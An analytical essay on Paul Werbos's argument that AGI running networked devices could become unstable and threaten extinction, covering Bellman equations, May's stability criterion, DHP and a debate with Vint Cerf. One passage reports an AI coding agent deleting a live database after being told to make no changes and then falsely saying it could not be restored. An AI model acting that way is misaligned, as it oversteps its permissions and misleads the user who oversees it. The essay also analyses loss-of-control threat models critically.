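# Paul Werbos on the Dangers of Artificial General Intelligence and the Internet of Things

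## Who Paul Werbos is and how his warning developed

Paul John Werbos (born 1947) is an American machine-learning researcher. His 1974 Harvard thesis was the first work to describe how backpropagation could train artificial neural networks, and most of today's AI depends on that method. From 1988 to 2015 he worked at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic research. Since retiring, he has warned, mostly on his blog, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) combined with the internet of things could cause human extinction.

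A neural network is a web of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Backpropagation takes the error in the network's output and works backward through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed so that the system can correct them all together. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Werbos recalls that he started with reinforcement learning, aiming to build a machine that learns how to act to reach goals. Such a machine needs a part that learns how the world behaves, and he developed backpropagation to train that part. He took the whole design to his Harvard committee in 1972, and by his account the professors told him to write his thesis on the piece they could understand. The National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* also describes backpropagation as a tool he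 devised for a larger decision-making system.

Other people had developed parts of the method. Arthur Bryson and Henry Kelley used an early version in control engineering, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying way of computing derivatives in a 1970 master's thesis. Neural network research grew rapidly after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. In the interview, Werbos denies that anyone rediscovered the method independently, but he declines to discuss the evidence.

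After about nine years building forecasting models at the Department of Energy, Werbos moved to NSF, where he ran the neural network programme. He left in mid-February 2015, so the "30 years" given in the interview is closer to 27. The biography printed with his 2026 conference talk, *Seeing the Sky*, gives 1989 to 1996 only as his dates as director of the neuroengineering programme. In 2008 he led an NSF initiative on "cognitive optimization and prediction", and one of its grants went to a team that included Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, both later leading figures in deep learning. The grant is on record, but Werbos's view that the whole deep learning revolution began with it is his own interpretation.

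The IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers, gave Werbos its 2022 Frank Rosenblatt Award, according to its awards booklet (IEEE, 2022). His September 2021 blog post, *Terrible news on out of control AI* (2021), includes the announcement under the heading "2021", but the full text he posted that December, *IEEE Citation for Frank Rosenblatt Award* (2021), is headed 2022. The citation covers backpropagation, reinforcement learning and time series analysis, so it is good reason to listen to him on how learning systems work, but it has no bearing on when humanity might die out.

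### Utility, value and his meaning of AGI

His warning rests on two quantities. The utility function, U, is the measure of success that a designer builds into a learning system: profit for a trading program, say, or food found and injuries avoided for an artificial mouse. U scores the present moment only. A system that always grabbed the most U on offer would eat the seed corn, so it also needs a value function, J, which estimates all the future utility it can still get from a given state. The mathematician Richard Bellman connected the two in the 1950s:

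J(x) = max E[U + γJ(x')]

Here x is the present state and x' is the next state. "Max" means that the system picks the best available action, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value of a state is therefore the highest expected sum of present utility and the discounted value of the next state.

Suppose the operator of a power plant can run a machine hard today, which gives a utility U of 10 and leaves a worn machine with a J of 50. Running it gently gives a U of only 6 but leaves a machine with a J of 60. With γ at 0.9, the hard run is worth 10 + 45 = 55 and the gentle run is worth 6 + 54 = 60. The gentle run is therefore better once J is counted, even though its immediate utility is lower.

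Solving the equation exactly requires knowing J for every possible state, and the number of states grows rapidly as variables are added. Practical systems instead learn an approximation of J from experience, often with a neural network. Werbos calls these methods reinforcement learning and approximate dynamic programming, or RLADP. His version of the task, in *From ADP to the Brain* (2014), is harder than the plant example because the learner never sees the true state X(t), only Y(t), a partial and noisy reading of it. X(t) depends on the previous state, the learner's last action and chance. The learner must maximize the expected U(Y) over time without knowing the rules by which X changes, so it has to learn to predict as well as to decide.

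His definition of AGI keeps that pairing. In *Artificial General Intelligence AGI*, posted on 28 November 2023, Werbos calls an AGI a "universal learning system" that can learn either to perform as well as possible in any environment or to predict any environment over time. Later in the post he defines it more narrowly, as a machine that takes in some measure U and learns the policy with the highest expected future U. His September 2021 post gave only the narrower definition, with the utility function hardwired.

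Werbos defines AGI by how a system learns, with no human threshold, and he treats it as a matter of degree, from the lamprey through the rat to the human and beyond. Most people who use the term mean a system that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks, or one that could do most office jobs. Under Werbos's definition, a machine with the general learning powers of a mouse would count, but one that had a vast stock of human skills and could no longer learn would not. He also rejects the Turing test because, he argues, Eliza, a crude early chat program, had already shown how little a conversation proves. He grants that others may define the term as they like, and his own usage can be loose. In *Dialogue with world's smartest LLM on what will decide on human extinction* (2026), he calls DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, one of the world's most truly intelligent AGIs without checking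 it against his definition.

The other half of the danger is the internet of things, the physical devices that computers sense and control over networks, such as a pacemaker that reports to a clinic. A learning system that acts through such a network tries to maximize its U by controlling machinery. *Learning How to Control*, a University of Notre Dame research proposal, gives the example of a factory whose sensors and machines send data to planning software in the cloud. Werbos knows the electric grid best, having run NSF research on it. In *Tough choices ahead for the human species* (2020), he describes the regional operators that manage about 70 percent of the electricity sold in the United States. Their computers send each generator a production target every five to fifteen minutes. He also counts autonomous weapons among the connected devices.

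### From research goal to first-ranked threat

In 2014 Werbos was asking for this technology to arrive sooner. His roadmap of that year set "Mouse Level Computational Intelligence" as a grand challenge for the century and divided the climb into four stages:

1. Vector intelligence treats the world as a plain list of numbers.
2. Spatial intelligence exploits regularities among them, such as those between pixels in an image, and so copes with far more variables.
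3. Temporal intelligence handles several time scales at once.
4. Creative intelligence maps the space of possible decisions and searches it.

He expected the first stage alone to take another 20 to 25 years or more, and thought engineers would be lucky to finish the fourth within a century. Live Science's *Describing Human Intelligence with Math* mentions an earlier roadmap of his in a 2009 paper.

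Werbos says that China took up the 2014 plan, while people in American intelligence got the US side stopped. He attributes the objection to a man from an intelligence agency in the interview, but to military intelligence contractors in the November 2023 post. He admits in the interview that his evidence is circumstantial, and he is the only source for the story.

By April 2017, Werbos had mentioned the danger in passing, writing in *How quantum effects could improve artificial intelligence* that some RLADP designs "pose serious global instability risks". *The Phenomenon of Man, Revised* (2019), a paper in a philosophy journal, ranks the four biggest threats to human existence. Nuclear war and the misuse of nuclear technology come first, followed by hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that he fears warming oceans will release, and then the misuse of biotechnology. The "Terminator" scenario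 for AI is fourth, and he says it could happen if people who do not understand the principles misuse his own work. He presents the ranking as his belief after studying the literature on such risks, and gives no probabilities.

Werbos first hinted at a date in April 2020, when he compared the ocean threat with the threat from the internet. He wrote that the ocean threat would take closer to a century than a decade to kill, and allowed an error of "a factor of two" either way for both. His wording is loose, but it seems to put the internet danger about ten years away. Taken literally, the margin of error gives a range of five to twenty years, or 2025 to 2040.

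In September 2021, Werbos answered a request, relayed by a colleague, for material on ten strategic threats for the office of the UN Secretary-General. One was loss of control over future AI. Werbos replied that this was "a certainty" rather than just a risk because, he argued, political and economic competition guarantees that smarter systems will displace less capable ones. In the same message, he expressed hope that people could survive by adapting, so he was not predicting certain extinction.

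In January 2022 Werbos moved AGI with the internet of things to the top of his list of threats. In *Internet requirements for human survival and issues beyond our solar system* (2022), he called these threats "by far the worst, most central and most immediate" and explained that he had come to understand the mathematics of the instabilities better. The entry rose from fourth place to first partly because he had broadened it. In 2019 it was a "Terminator" scenario, but by 2022 it covered all the instabilities arising from the new internet, including cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and even the threat of civil war, all of which he now classed as symptoms.

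Two months later he debated the question with Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. This account comes only from Werbos's *Brief summary of deep debate on how serious are the threats* (2022). Cerf set out current policy thinking, which assumes that dangerous AGI is far away, and pointed to object-recognition problems that the neural networks under discussion could not handle. Werbos answered that the second stage of his roadmap already handled them, and that China was developing it. They disagreed about the state of the art and probably also about what to look for, since the warning signs of a machine with human abilities differ from those of general learners in charge of equipment.

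The 2022 reply is hard to reconcile with the 2014 timetable, under which even the first stage would take decades. This need not undermine the warning, though, because Werbos had argued in 2021 that limiting how intelligent machines become would not solve the problem, which implies that they could be dangerous before reaching the highest stage.

In May 2023 he posted his answers to questions from the Millennium Project, a futures-research network on whose planning committee he serves. Introducing them on his blog, Werbos (2023) called the new developments "much greater and more imminent" than policy makers knew, but he named no year. The year-end post *Imminent threat of human global suicide within a decade* (2025) gave a time frame in its title. By then the emphasis had shifted to three ongoing wars and the new weapons coming into use in them. On 2 April 2026 he addressed friends who feared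 for the species "even through the next ten years". Nine days later, introducing the DeepSeek exchange, he asked whether extinction might come within ten years or a hundred.

He derives none of these dates. In the 2025 post he appeals to subjective probability, the practice of putting odds on events that have no track record, which he learned from the decision theorists Thomas Schelling and Howard Raiffa at Harvard. The appeal is reasonable, since there are no past cases of human extinction to count. But the method requires a stated number and reasons to revise it, and he gives neither in the post. His only figure is in the April 2026 dialogue, where he puts the chance of extinction "much higher than .00001%", a floor of one in ten million that almost anyone could accept. His horizon stayed at roughly ten years from 2020 to 2026. The broad margin he gave in 2020 allows for this, but it also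 makes the forecast very hard to test.

### The record

Only a small part of Werbos's writing on the subject went through a publisher. That part includes the papers and a book chapter, *The New AI*, which covers the basic concepts of the field and the dangers and opportunities it brings to connected devices. The chapter appeared in *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Neural Networks and Brain Computing* (2019) and again in the second edition, edited by Kozma, Alippi and colleagues (2023). The rest of his output consists of talks, interviews and many blog posts. Several posts are emails he pasted in with a few lines of introduction, and they depend on attachments and earlier correspondence.

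Werbos mixes engineering with speculation. The 2019 paper that ranks the four threats is mainly about a theory that humanity belongs to a "noosphere", a living organism made largely of dark matter. The Bellman equation does not depend on that theory, and a reader can reject the theory and still take the argument about learning systems seriously.

The spoken material needs checking for both transcription errors and mistakes of memory. In an early transcript from Mind Matters (2021), Werbos calls NSF "the greatest temporal truth there ever was"; the later one has "temple of truth", which makes sense, but Andrew Ng's name is still misspelled as "Andrew Ung". Mind Matters also offers the audio, nearly two hours long, for checking the wording. Werbos's memory was wrong on at least one point. Asked what post Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose report inspired NSF, had held there, he said he thought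 Bush was the first director, but that was Alan Waterman.

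## Why he expects AGI and networked machines to become unstable

Werbos has never set out his case as a single chain of reasoning. A reader has to assemble it from posts and talks between 2021 and 2026. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Firms and states compete, and the side with the smarter control systems tends to win, so each of them deploys smarter systems.
2. Control of physical equipment passes from people to algorithms.
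3. The algorithms respond to one another faster than people can spot a mistake and correct it.
4. The combined system settles into a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everybody, or it breaks down.

He believes either outcome could end the human species. Few people would dispute that competition and automation are under way, but the last step, and the claim that it could lead to extinction, are harder to support.

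### Competition and the "metal cockroaches"

Werbos gave his fullest statement on the subject in the September 2021 post, where he called loss of control "a certainty" because of competition. He wrote that controllable "things" already outnumbered people and that intelligence controls which signals get through. He concluded that trying to "control" such systems was "utterly unrealistic" and that nobody should trust those who promise to do it.

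He does not define "out of control". In the same message he describes today's internet as already out of control, so by that standard his prediction was true when he made it. If he means machines that nobody can switch off, the competition argument does not establish that they will exist. Competition gives a developer a reason to keep deploying, and perhaps to skimp on testing. But it also gives the developer a reason to keep its product obedient, since a control system that ignores its owner is little use against rivals.

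Werbos described the shift of control to machines in Project Save the World's *Episode 428 Our Future*, a video discussion from March 2022. He said that computer systems now run all physical plant "from factories to pacemakers in your body", and that algorithms and chips make more decisions than humans do. He also said that robots now outnumber people, depending on how one defines a robot. That definition matters a great deal, because a broad one could include thermostats, and even a billion thermostats would not amount to a transfer of power. The transcript is machine-generated, and Project Save the World asks people to check it against the video before citing it.

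In the same discussion he warned that if the internet evolves at random, life will be "like being run by metal cockroaches". The image comes from plans that, by his account, NSF and NASA once studied for using hordes of machines to exploit the Moon's resources. In 2021 he had described these machines as intelligent enough to survive and dominate, but not refined enough to benefit humans or avoid longer-term risks. In 2022 he said that the people working on the plan could predict that the machines would go out of control. He names no report or model behind the prediction.

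The cockroaches help to explain an apparent contradiction. Werbos says that smarter systems will dominate, yet in the 2021 post he complains that developers are rushing out "top down low intelligence solutions". Presumably he means that competition favours whatever wins soon, and a machine can be clever enough to win without being able to foresee the consequences. He does not want a simple slowdown either, because he compares AGI development to riding a bicycle, where going slower may be less stable.

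The comparison is weak in one respect, because cockroaches breed, while machines left alone on the Moon would have to mine and refine materials and build their own replacements. Today's networked devices come from factories that people supply, and they run on electricity that people help generate.

Werbos says little directly about speed, but engineers are planning systems that fit his description. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), in *Agentic IoT*, survey the use of AI agents in connected devices and propose a design with three levels. Agents on the devices would sense and act within milliseconds, agents on nearby servers within seconds, and agents in the cloud within minutes or hours. A human supervisor could keep up only with the agents in the cloud. However, the design includes a software module that checks commands against safety limits before they reach the equipment. Automatic checks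 can be as fast as automatic control, so slow human reactions alone do not determine whether the system is safe. The harder problem is commands that look safe individually but cause harm in combination.

### The Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between quickly deploying a new control system and coordinating with the other on testing and safeguards. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

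| | B coordinates | B deploys fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A coordinates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A deploys fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B coordinates, A gets 4 by deploying fast and 3 by coordinating. If B deploys fast, A gets 2 by deploying fast and 1 by coordinating. Deploying fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 2, although both could have had 3 by coordinating. That outcome is a Pareto optimum, since neither could do better without the other doing worse.

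The result depends on the numbers. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that deploys fast. Deploying fast then brings 2 against a cautious rival and 0 against a fast one, so coordinating is better in both cases. Werbos must think such changes are possible, because he campaigns for treaties. If they are, competition does not guarantee the bad outcome, and his "certainty" is a forecast that governments will fail to act.

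He also stretches the term "Nash equilibrium". In 2021 he called it another name for the "war of all against all", Thomas Hobbes's phrase for life without government, and he used the phrase again in *Cybersocial Contract* (Werbos, 2026). Many Nash equilibria are harmless. When everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by moving to the left. An equilibrium between developers is also itself stable, whereas the instability he fears is in the machinery they deploy. He needs a reason to think a steady race between firms will produce an unstable network, and he looks for one in ecology.

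### Robert May's stability criterion

In his 2023 answers to the Millennium Project, Werbos wrote that new hardware, AI and the internet of things together form a system more complicated and more sensitive to small decisions than any humans have survived. He compared the change to those Robert May modelled in *Stability and Complexity in Model Ecosystems*, and said those changes "resulted in species extinction in most cases".

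May, a physicist who turned to ecology, published the book in 1973. Many ecologists then believed that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones, and he tested the idea mathematically. His model starts with every population at a steady level and follows what happens after a small disturbance. Left alone, each species returns to its steady level at a rate of 1. Any two species interact with probability C. The strength of each interaction is a random number that averages zero, and σ measures its typical size. With S species in all, a large system of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

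σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1. SC is roughly the number of other species that affect each one. Their pushes are random and partly cancel out, so the combined push grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable as long as that push is weaker than each species' own tendency to recover.

Suppose the species are instead controllers on a network, with σ = 0.05 and C = 0.1. With 1,000 controllers, each interacts with about 100 others, so σ√(SC) is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 and a disturbance dies away. With 10,000 controllers, each interacts with about 1,000 others, so σ√(SC) is 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6, and a disturbance grows, even though no individual controller has become worse. This established mathematical result supports Werbos's general idea that a system can be unstable even when each of its parts is stable.

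It is less clear that the formula fits the internet of things. The example held C at 0.1 while the network grew, which gave every controller ten times as many partners. If each of the 10,000 controllers still dealt with only 100 others, C would fall to 0.01 and σ√(SC) would stay at 0.5. Under May's formula, growth doesn't make a network less stable unless each component also gains more connections or stronger ones. Engineers can also strengthen the components' own tendency to recover. Doubling it raises the limit from 1 to 2, which makes the larger network in the example stable again.

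Engineered networks are not random, either. In 2012 the ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed that the pattern of interactions changes May's limit. A system is more stable if its pairs work like predator and prey, where more prey feed the predator and more predators hold back the prey. It is less stable if the members of each pair both harm or both help each other. A heater and its thermostat resemble predator and prey, because heat triggers the thermostat, which then cuts the heat. Much of control engineering consists of such loops. Rival trading programs or opposing weapons are closer to competitors. The finding therefore weakens Werbos's worry about ordinary industrial control but strengthens it where controllers work against one another.

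Werbos does not estimate S, C or σ for any real network, so his argument does not show whether the internet of things is past the limit. A network past the limit would not necessarily destroy anyone, because May's criterion covers only small disturbances around one equilibrium. If the system leaves that equilibrium, it may settle into another, swing back and forth, or lose some of its components. In August 2003, a cascade of failures on the North American grid, which began while a software fault had silenced a control room's alarms, cut off power to about 50 million people. Operators restored most of the power within days.

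It is also hard to tell which part of the network corresponds to humanity. In April 2026 Werbos compared people to the "top dog species" that have died out, and wrote about radical changes in the food chain and the means of production. That suggests a different mechanism, in which machines take over the resources people live on. May's criterion does not describe such a takeover, and Werbos does not say which resources people would lose.

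### From disruption to extinction

In the January 2022 post where he ranked the new internet as the worst threat, Werbos lists several routes to disaster, including autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, civil war, unemployment above 70 percent, and an economic collapse caused by "short circuits in the world economy". He does not explain where the 70 percent comes from.

Autonomous weapons are the most direct route. In 2021 Werbos wrote of "slaughterbots", small drones that find and kill people without a human decision, and said that "some of us have seen them". Such weapons could kill on a huge scale. But to kill everyone, they would have to reach every inhabited place and keep operating after the war that launched them ended, and someone or something would have to keep building and charging them.

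Cyberwar causes harm less directly. In the March 2022 discussion, Werbos said that hidden backdoors in software and chips leave the power grid, communications and digital currencies open to attack. A city that lost electricity for months would run short of water, food and medicine, and very many people could die. But an attack that travels over a network becomes less able to spread as the network fails, and the people who depend least on the network would suffer least. An economic collapse could also cause famine and disorder, but if machines were still producing the goods, even unemployment above 70 percent would be largely a problem of how to distribute them.

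Escalation to war is a more plausible path to mass death. Jerome Glenn, the head of the Millennium Project, pointed out in the same discussion that nobody knows how much cyber damage to a NATO country would bring the whole alliance into a war. In December 2025 Werbos wrote that he feared a confusion like the one that caused the First World War, but with far more powerful weapons, and he named nuclear technology as one of the central ones. He also alleged, without offering evidence, that factions in the Chinese military were planning a new war. Nuclear weapons might cause most of the deaths in such an escalation, and he lists the misuse of nuclear technology as a separate threat. AGI could still trigger the war, but he cannot count the same deaths under both threats.

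Two of the dangers Werbos describes, machines that hunt people down and a general breakdown, also work against each other. The machines would need power, spare parts and communications, which a breakdown would take away. To show that instability leads to extinction, Werbos would have to explain how the machines could survive a collapse that people could not, or how the collapse would kill even people who live without the network. He explains neither, which is the largest gap in his argument.

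### The exchange with Vint Cerf

Werbos debated Vint Cerf on World Futures Day, a 24-hour online conversation that the Millennium Project organises every year. Its *Wow! The 9th World Futures Day 24-hour conversation around the world!* (2022) confirms that both men took part and that Cerf discussed the future of the internet and AI, but it quotes only one remark by Cerf, "Enjoyed the dialogue!" Werbos adds in his own summary that Cerf asked for tangible examples of the more advanced technology, and that he cited a paper in reply. Werbos wrote that the policies Cerf described assume dangerous AGI is far off. He presents this as Cerf's own view, but his wording leaves Cerf's opinion uncertain.

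Cerf's published remarks show a consistent worry about the internet of things, but unlike Werbos's, it does not involve AGI. According to Nextgov's *Vint Cerf* (2016), he worried about faulty software in machines that run by themselves, and imagined the headline "100,000 Refrigerators Attack Bank of America". He did not fear a robot takeover, partly because AI was not sophisticated enough.

In The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), which also printed Werbos's comparison with May, Cerf suggested that AGI agents from different countries could misunderstand each other and cause chaos. He and his colleagues had tried a small test of this by pasting messages between Google's Bard and ChatGPT, and the conversation stayed reasonable.

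In *Vint Cerf*, an interview by Battelle (2024), Cerf described what he called a cascade failure, in which a phone stops working, so its owner cannot receive a login code, cannot open an email and misses the message that would have saved the company. A year later, Cerf (2025) wrote that misunderstandings and complex dependencies among AI agents could bring "considerable turmoil".

Vint Cerf's most recent comments go furthest. In April 2026, Pickard asked him in *Internet Creator Vint Cerf on AI, AGI & What Comes Next* whether AGI already exists, and Cerf said yes, in some domains. He said he was "terrified" by agents whose actions have real-world consequences. When asked whether hostile swarms of them could bring down financial systems or electrical grids, he answered "certainly".

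Cerf has therefore come to share much of Werbos's concern about interacting machines and people's dependence on them. But the losses Cerf describes are bankruptcies, power cuts and a Ferrari that its buyer cannot afford. He asks for audit trails and clear liability, which would help only if people survived the failure.

Anyone who assumed in 2022 that general abilities were far away underestimated the pace of AI progress. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This does not prove that Werbos was right about the state of the art in 2022, because he pointed to his own roadmap and the advance came largely through language models.

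A model's high score on a reasoning test also doesn't show who, or what, controls physical equipment, since factories may still run on fixed rules. Sevinç and colleagues found in 2026 that most systems combining AI with connected devices still use models built for one task, such as spotting a fault in sensor data. Planning, learning and coordination across whole systems remain limited.

### Comparison with real failures

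In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database after Lemkin had told it to make no further changes, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

The deletion supports Werbos's point that a machine can act before anyone can correct it, but it doesn't show the other steps in his argument. It involved a single agent working on one customer's data, with no rival controllers reacting to it and no physical machinery. Lemkin got the data back, and Replit announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

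A year earlier, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on. The damage was widespread because many organisations ran the same product. One machine's crash did not cause others to crash, so the failure is poor evidence of the kind of instability May's model describes.

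No AGI was involved, but AI could make such failures more common. If AI finds software flaws faster, organisations may rush their repairs, which can introduce new faults. That would be a mild case of what Werbos describes, in which pressure to move fast makes a system less reliable.

However, a system that stops working normally need not cause deaths. In January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide after the system that sends safety notices to pilots failed. Aviation can stop safely by keeping aircraft on the ground. A pacemaker has no safe way to stop, and a power grid can shut down only by cutting off the people who depend on it.

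## Which AGI designs he considers most dangerous

A network's stability depends partly on what its machines maximize and how they learn to do it. Between 2020 and 2023, Werbos warned against several kinds of design, some of which he believes his own research made possible. Some are not AGI in his sense. For example, a controller that ignores the future does not maximize utility over time, but it can still run a power grid.

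### A central optimizer that treats people as things

In September 2021 Werbos wrote that governments and corporations were moving toward mammal-level AI that maximizes "a central U over time", where U is the system's built-in measure of success. He warned that such a system increasingly treats people as things in the internet of things. He added that "part of this is my fault", since developers were taking this path only because the mathematics and tools existed.

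Suppose a central computer runs a city's electricity, and its utility function U counts only the cost of supply. Cutting off a family's heating would save money, and the computer could do it without malfunctioning, because its designers left the harm to the family out of U.

Werbos does not object to central control as such. In his April 2020 post, he praised the American regional grid operators, whose computers also give orders to every generator. Their utility function comes from algorithms that "add up" the inputs of a vast number of independent people, rather than from a state body, and he wants other systems to get theirs in a similar way. This method has its own bias, because a market weighs people's wishes by what they can pay, so a family that cannot pay may still lose its heating.

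Werbos suggested another possible source of U in a 1998 technical paper, *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*. A human supervisor could pass down something like their own J, the learned estimate of long-term value, for the machine to use as its U. A supervisor who expects a cold night to make people ill would assign a low value to disconnection, and the machine would take that into account immediately. This could work for one supervisor and one machine, but it leaves open whose J to use when millions of people disagree.

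In the 2020 post Werbos also nicknamed three efforts he thought were competing to integrate the world's networks: "Godzilla" in parts of China, "King Kong" in the US military and "the Borg" at the consulting firm Accenture. He considered them all well-meaning. He did not describe their algorithms, so readers cannot check whether any of them works as he fears.

### Controllers without foresight

Suppose a controller can take 10 units of utility once, after which the system collapses and yields nothing, or 6 units in every period. An optimizer that looks only at the present takes the 10. A system that has learned J compares the totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the steady option is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, and the system chooses it. With a discount factor of 0.4, both options are worth 10, and below that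 even a system with a perfect J would choose the collapse.

In the 1998 paper, Werbos describes a fisherman who controls a lake and has a quota to meet. After a small dip in the fish population, the catch falls short. The fisherman fishes harder the next month and meets the quota, but takes young fish that would have grown. The fisherman then has to work harder every month, until the whole population dies. A controller that corrects only the next period's error can fail in the same way.

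The story illustrates a gap in the theory of adaptive control, which deals with controllers that adjust themselves as they run. The standard stability proofs assumed that the designer knew in advance whether pushing harder would raise or lower the output. In the lake, fishing harder raises the catch now and lowers it later. According to Werbos, Lyle Ungar of the University of Pennsylvania found that the most advanced adaptive controllers of the time were unstable on a standard bioreactor problem, which resembles the lake except that the operator harvests cells. Methods that accounted for longer-term effects later solved the same problem. Because other researchers ran these tests, they are better evidence than most of what Werbos offers.

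Werbos's real-world example is the electric grid, which he says relies mainly on "one shot" optimization with no foresight. He proposes a replacement that plans power flows over time and under uncertainty. The grid does have some foresight, because operators decide a day ahead which plants to start. But a day is very short compared with the century or so over which he expects warming oceans to become deadly.

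### AlphaGo with ad hoc rules

AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its neural networks proposed moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. In 2020 Werbos suspected, without naming a project, that computer scientists were building a similar system to integrate the internet, constrained only by "kludges", or improvised rules.

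One of his two objections was that such rules are a path to "mutual extinction", though he did not explain how. The most likely reason is that a rule stops only what its author foresaw. If a rule forbids a grid controller from cutting power to hospitals, the controller may still cut power to the pumping station that supplies their water.

His other objection was that systems like AlphaGo do not scale well to many variables. AlphaGo's value network reduces a whole position to one number, which gives little information about which of many variables needs to change. Experience since then has been mixed. Developers now use reinforcement learning, often with a single score per attempt, to adjust language models that have billions of weights, so one number can train a very large system. But AlphaGo could also simulate its game perfectly, while Werbos was writing about controlling physical networks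 such as a national grid, which nobody can model exactly.

### DHP, "scalable" but not "sustainable"

Werbos's answer to the scaling problem was dual heuristic programming (DHP), which he first published in 1977. DHP does not learn J itself. It learns how much J would change if each variable changed slightly. Economists call such a figure a shadow price, the value of having one more unit of something. For a fixed way of choosing actions, the price λᵢ of variable xᵢ is

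λᵢ = ∂U/∂xᵢ + γ Σⱼ λⱼ′ ∂xⱼ′/∂xᵢ

averaged over random outcomes. The first term is the effect of a little more xᵢ on present utility. The second adds up its effects on every variable in the next period, each multiplied by that variable's price then and discounted by γ.

An extra unit of water in a reservoir, for example, might add 2 to utility today. Four fifths of it will remain tomorrow, when a full unit will be worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the extra unit is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 9.2 today.

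Suppose a network has 1,000 variables, and a system that learns J as a single number finds that its estimate was 5 too low. The error does not show which variables the system undervalued, and working that out takes many more experiences. DHP gets 1,000 errors from the same experience, one for each variable, so it can correct its estimates for all of them at once.

The extra information comes from a model of how each variable affects the others, and a faulty model produces faulty prices. The learned prices may also contradict each other, so that two routes between the same two states imply different changes in J, which is impossible for a real value function. Werbos designed a more complicated method, globalized DHP (GDHP), partly to prevent this.

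By 1998, controllers from this family had outperformed other methods in simulations of missile interception and of cars skidding on ice. Only one physical implementation had been published, a ball-and-beam balancing task. These results support DHP as an engineering method, but the problems were far smaller than the world economy.

In 2020 Werbos wrote that DHP was scalable but "not sustainable in the original version", explaining that "stable" and "sustainable" end up meaning the same thing in such volatile systems. He illustrated the danger with a story from 1991, when a Boeing executive told him to watch *Terminator 2* because it showed what his work on missile defence was starting to do to people. He summarised the film for control engineers by saying that an intelligent controller had "a minor stability problem in one of the equations".

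### What he proved about stability

According to his 2020 post, Werbos learned in 1990 how to solve the basic stability problems, even for linear systems (those in which effects are proportional to their causes) with many variables. He says chapter 13 of the *Handbook of Intelligent Control* (1992) analyses DHP and gives the changes that make it stable.

His 1998 paper takes a less favourable view of the methods then available. It examines the "critic", the part of the system that learns J or its derivatives. Werbos assumed a linear system that the critic can observe completely, with costs that rise with the square of the error. He held the controller and the model of the world fixed, so that only the critic learned, and he assumed infinitely small learning steps. He then asked whether a critic with the correct weights would keep them, on average, despite random disturbances, and whether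 one with the wrong weights would move reliably toward the correct ones.

His extremely strict standard for the second question was that a single quadratic measure of the error in the weights must never increase, whatever sequence of situations the critic is given. This includes even "a movie made by a devil", edited to disrupt learning.

| Way of training the critic | Stays at the correct weights despite noise? | Passes the strict stability test? |
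|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DHP, GDHP and HDP (which learns J as one number) | Yes | Almost never |
| Versions that also count the effect of each correction on the target | Almost never | Yes, without noise |
| Two-sample method | Yes | Yes, but it learns slowly |

Ordinary DHP fails because it doesn't account for shifts in its own target. It corrects today's prices toward a target calculated from tomorrow's prices, but the same weights produce both, so each correction also shifts the target. The exceptions implied by "almost never" are special cases, such as systems in which any two variables affect each other equally strongly.

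A DHP controller can fail this test without running out of control. Werbos calls the test far stricter than practice requires. He cites John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, who proved that a simpler related method is stable under certain conditions, chiefly that its training examples come from the process it is learning about. The proofs cover only the critic, and the paper leaves open whether a whole system is stable when the critic, controller and model all learn together.

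DHP lacked a general proof. In *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a short companion paper, Werbos points out that no low-cost controller that learns in real time had one, whether neural or traditional, even for linear systems.

The 1998 paper is also hard to reconcile with his later account that he had solved the basic problems by 1990. He wrote in the paper that no existing way of training the critic passed his test. The two statements are compatible only if the earlier solution met a weaker standard.

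The 1998 paper also describes a simpler protection, which is to train a controller in advance and stop its learning before putting it to use. Aerospace engineers find that this makes government approval easier. The controller's weights then cannot drift, but it may cope badly with something its designers never simulated, such as the loss of a wing.

### The origin of the conflict-of-interest rules

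In 2020, Werbos wrote that "one key lesson" from his stability work was that designers must hardwire strict conflict-of-interest rules into the decision system to avoid catastrophic failure. These rules limit which parts of a system may influence or reward which others. He compared them to an immune system that an intelligent network needs alongside its brain.

The 1998 paper does not mention such rules. The closest thing in it is the two-sample method, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1995. It uses one random draw to measure the critic's error and an independent draw to set the direction of the correction, so that the same chance variation cannot distort both. This resembles a separation of duties, but it applies to random numbers inside a learning rule. It does not show that a network will collapse unless its code restricts who may reward whom. In one respect, the mathematics supports less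 separation, since ordinary DHP keeps the target out of its correction and fails the test, while the methods that pass account for the target's movement.

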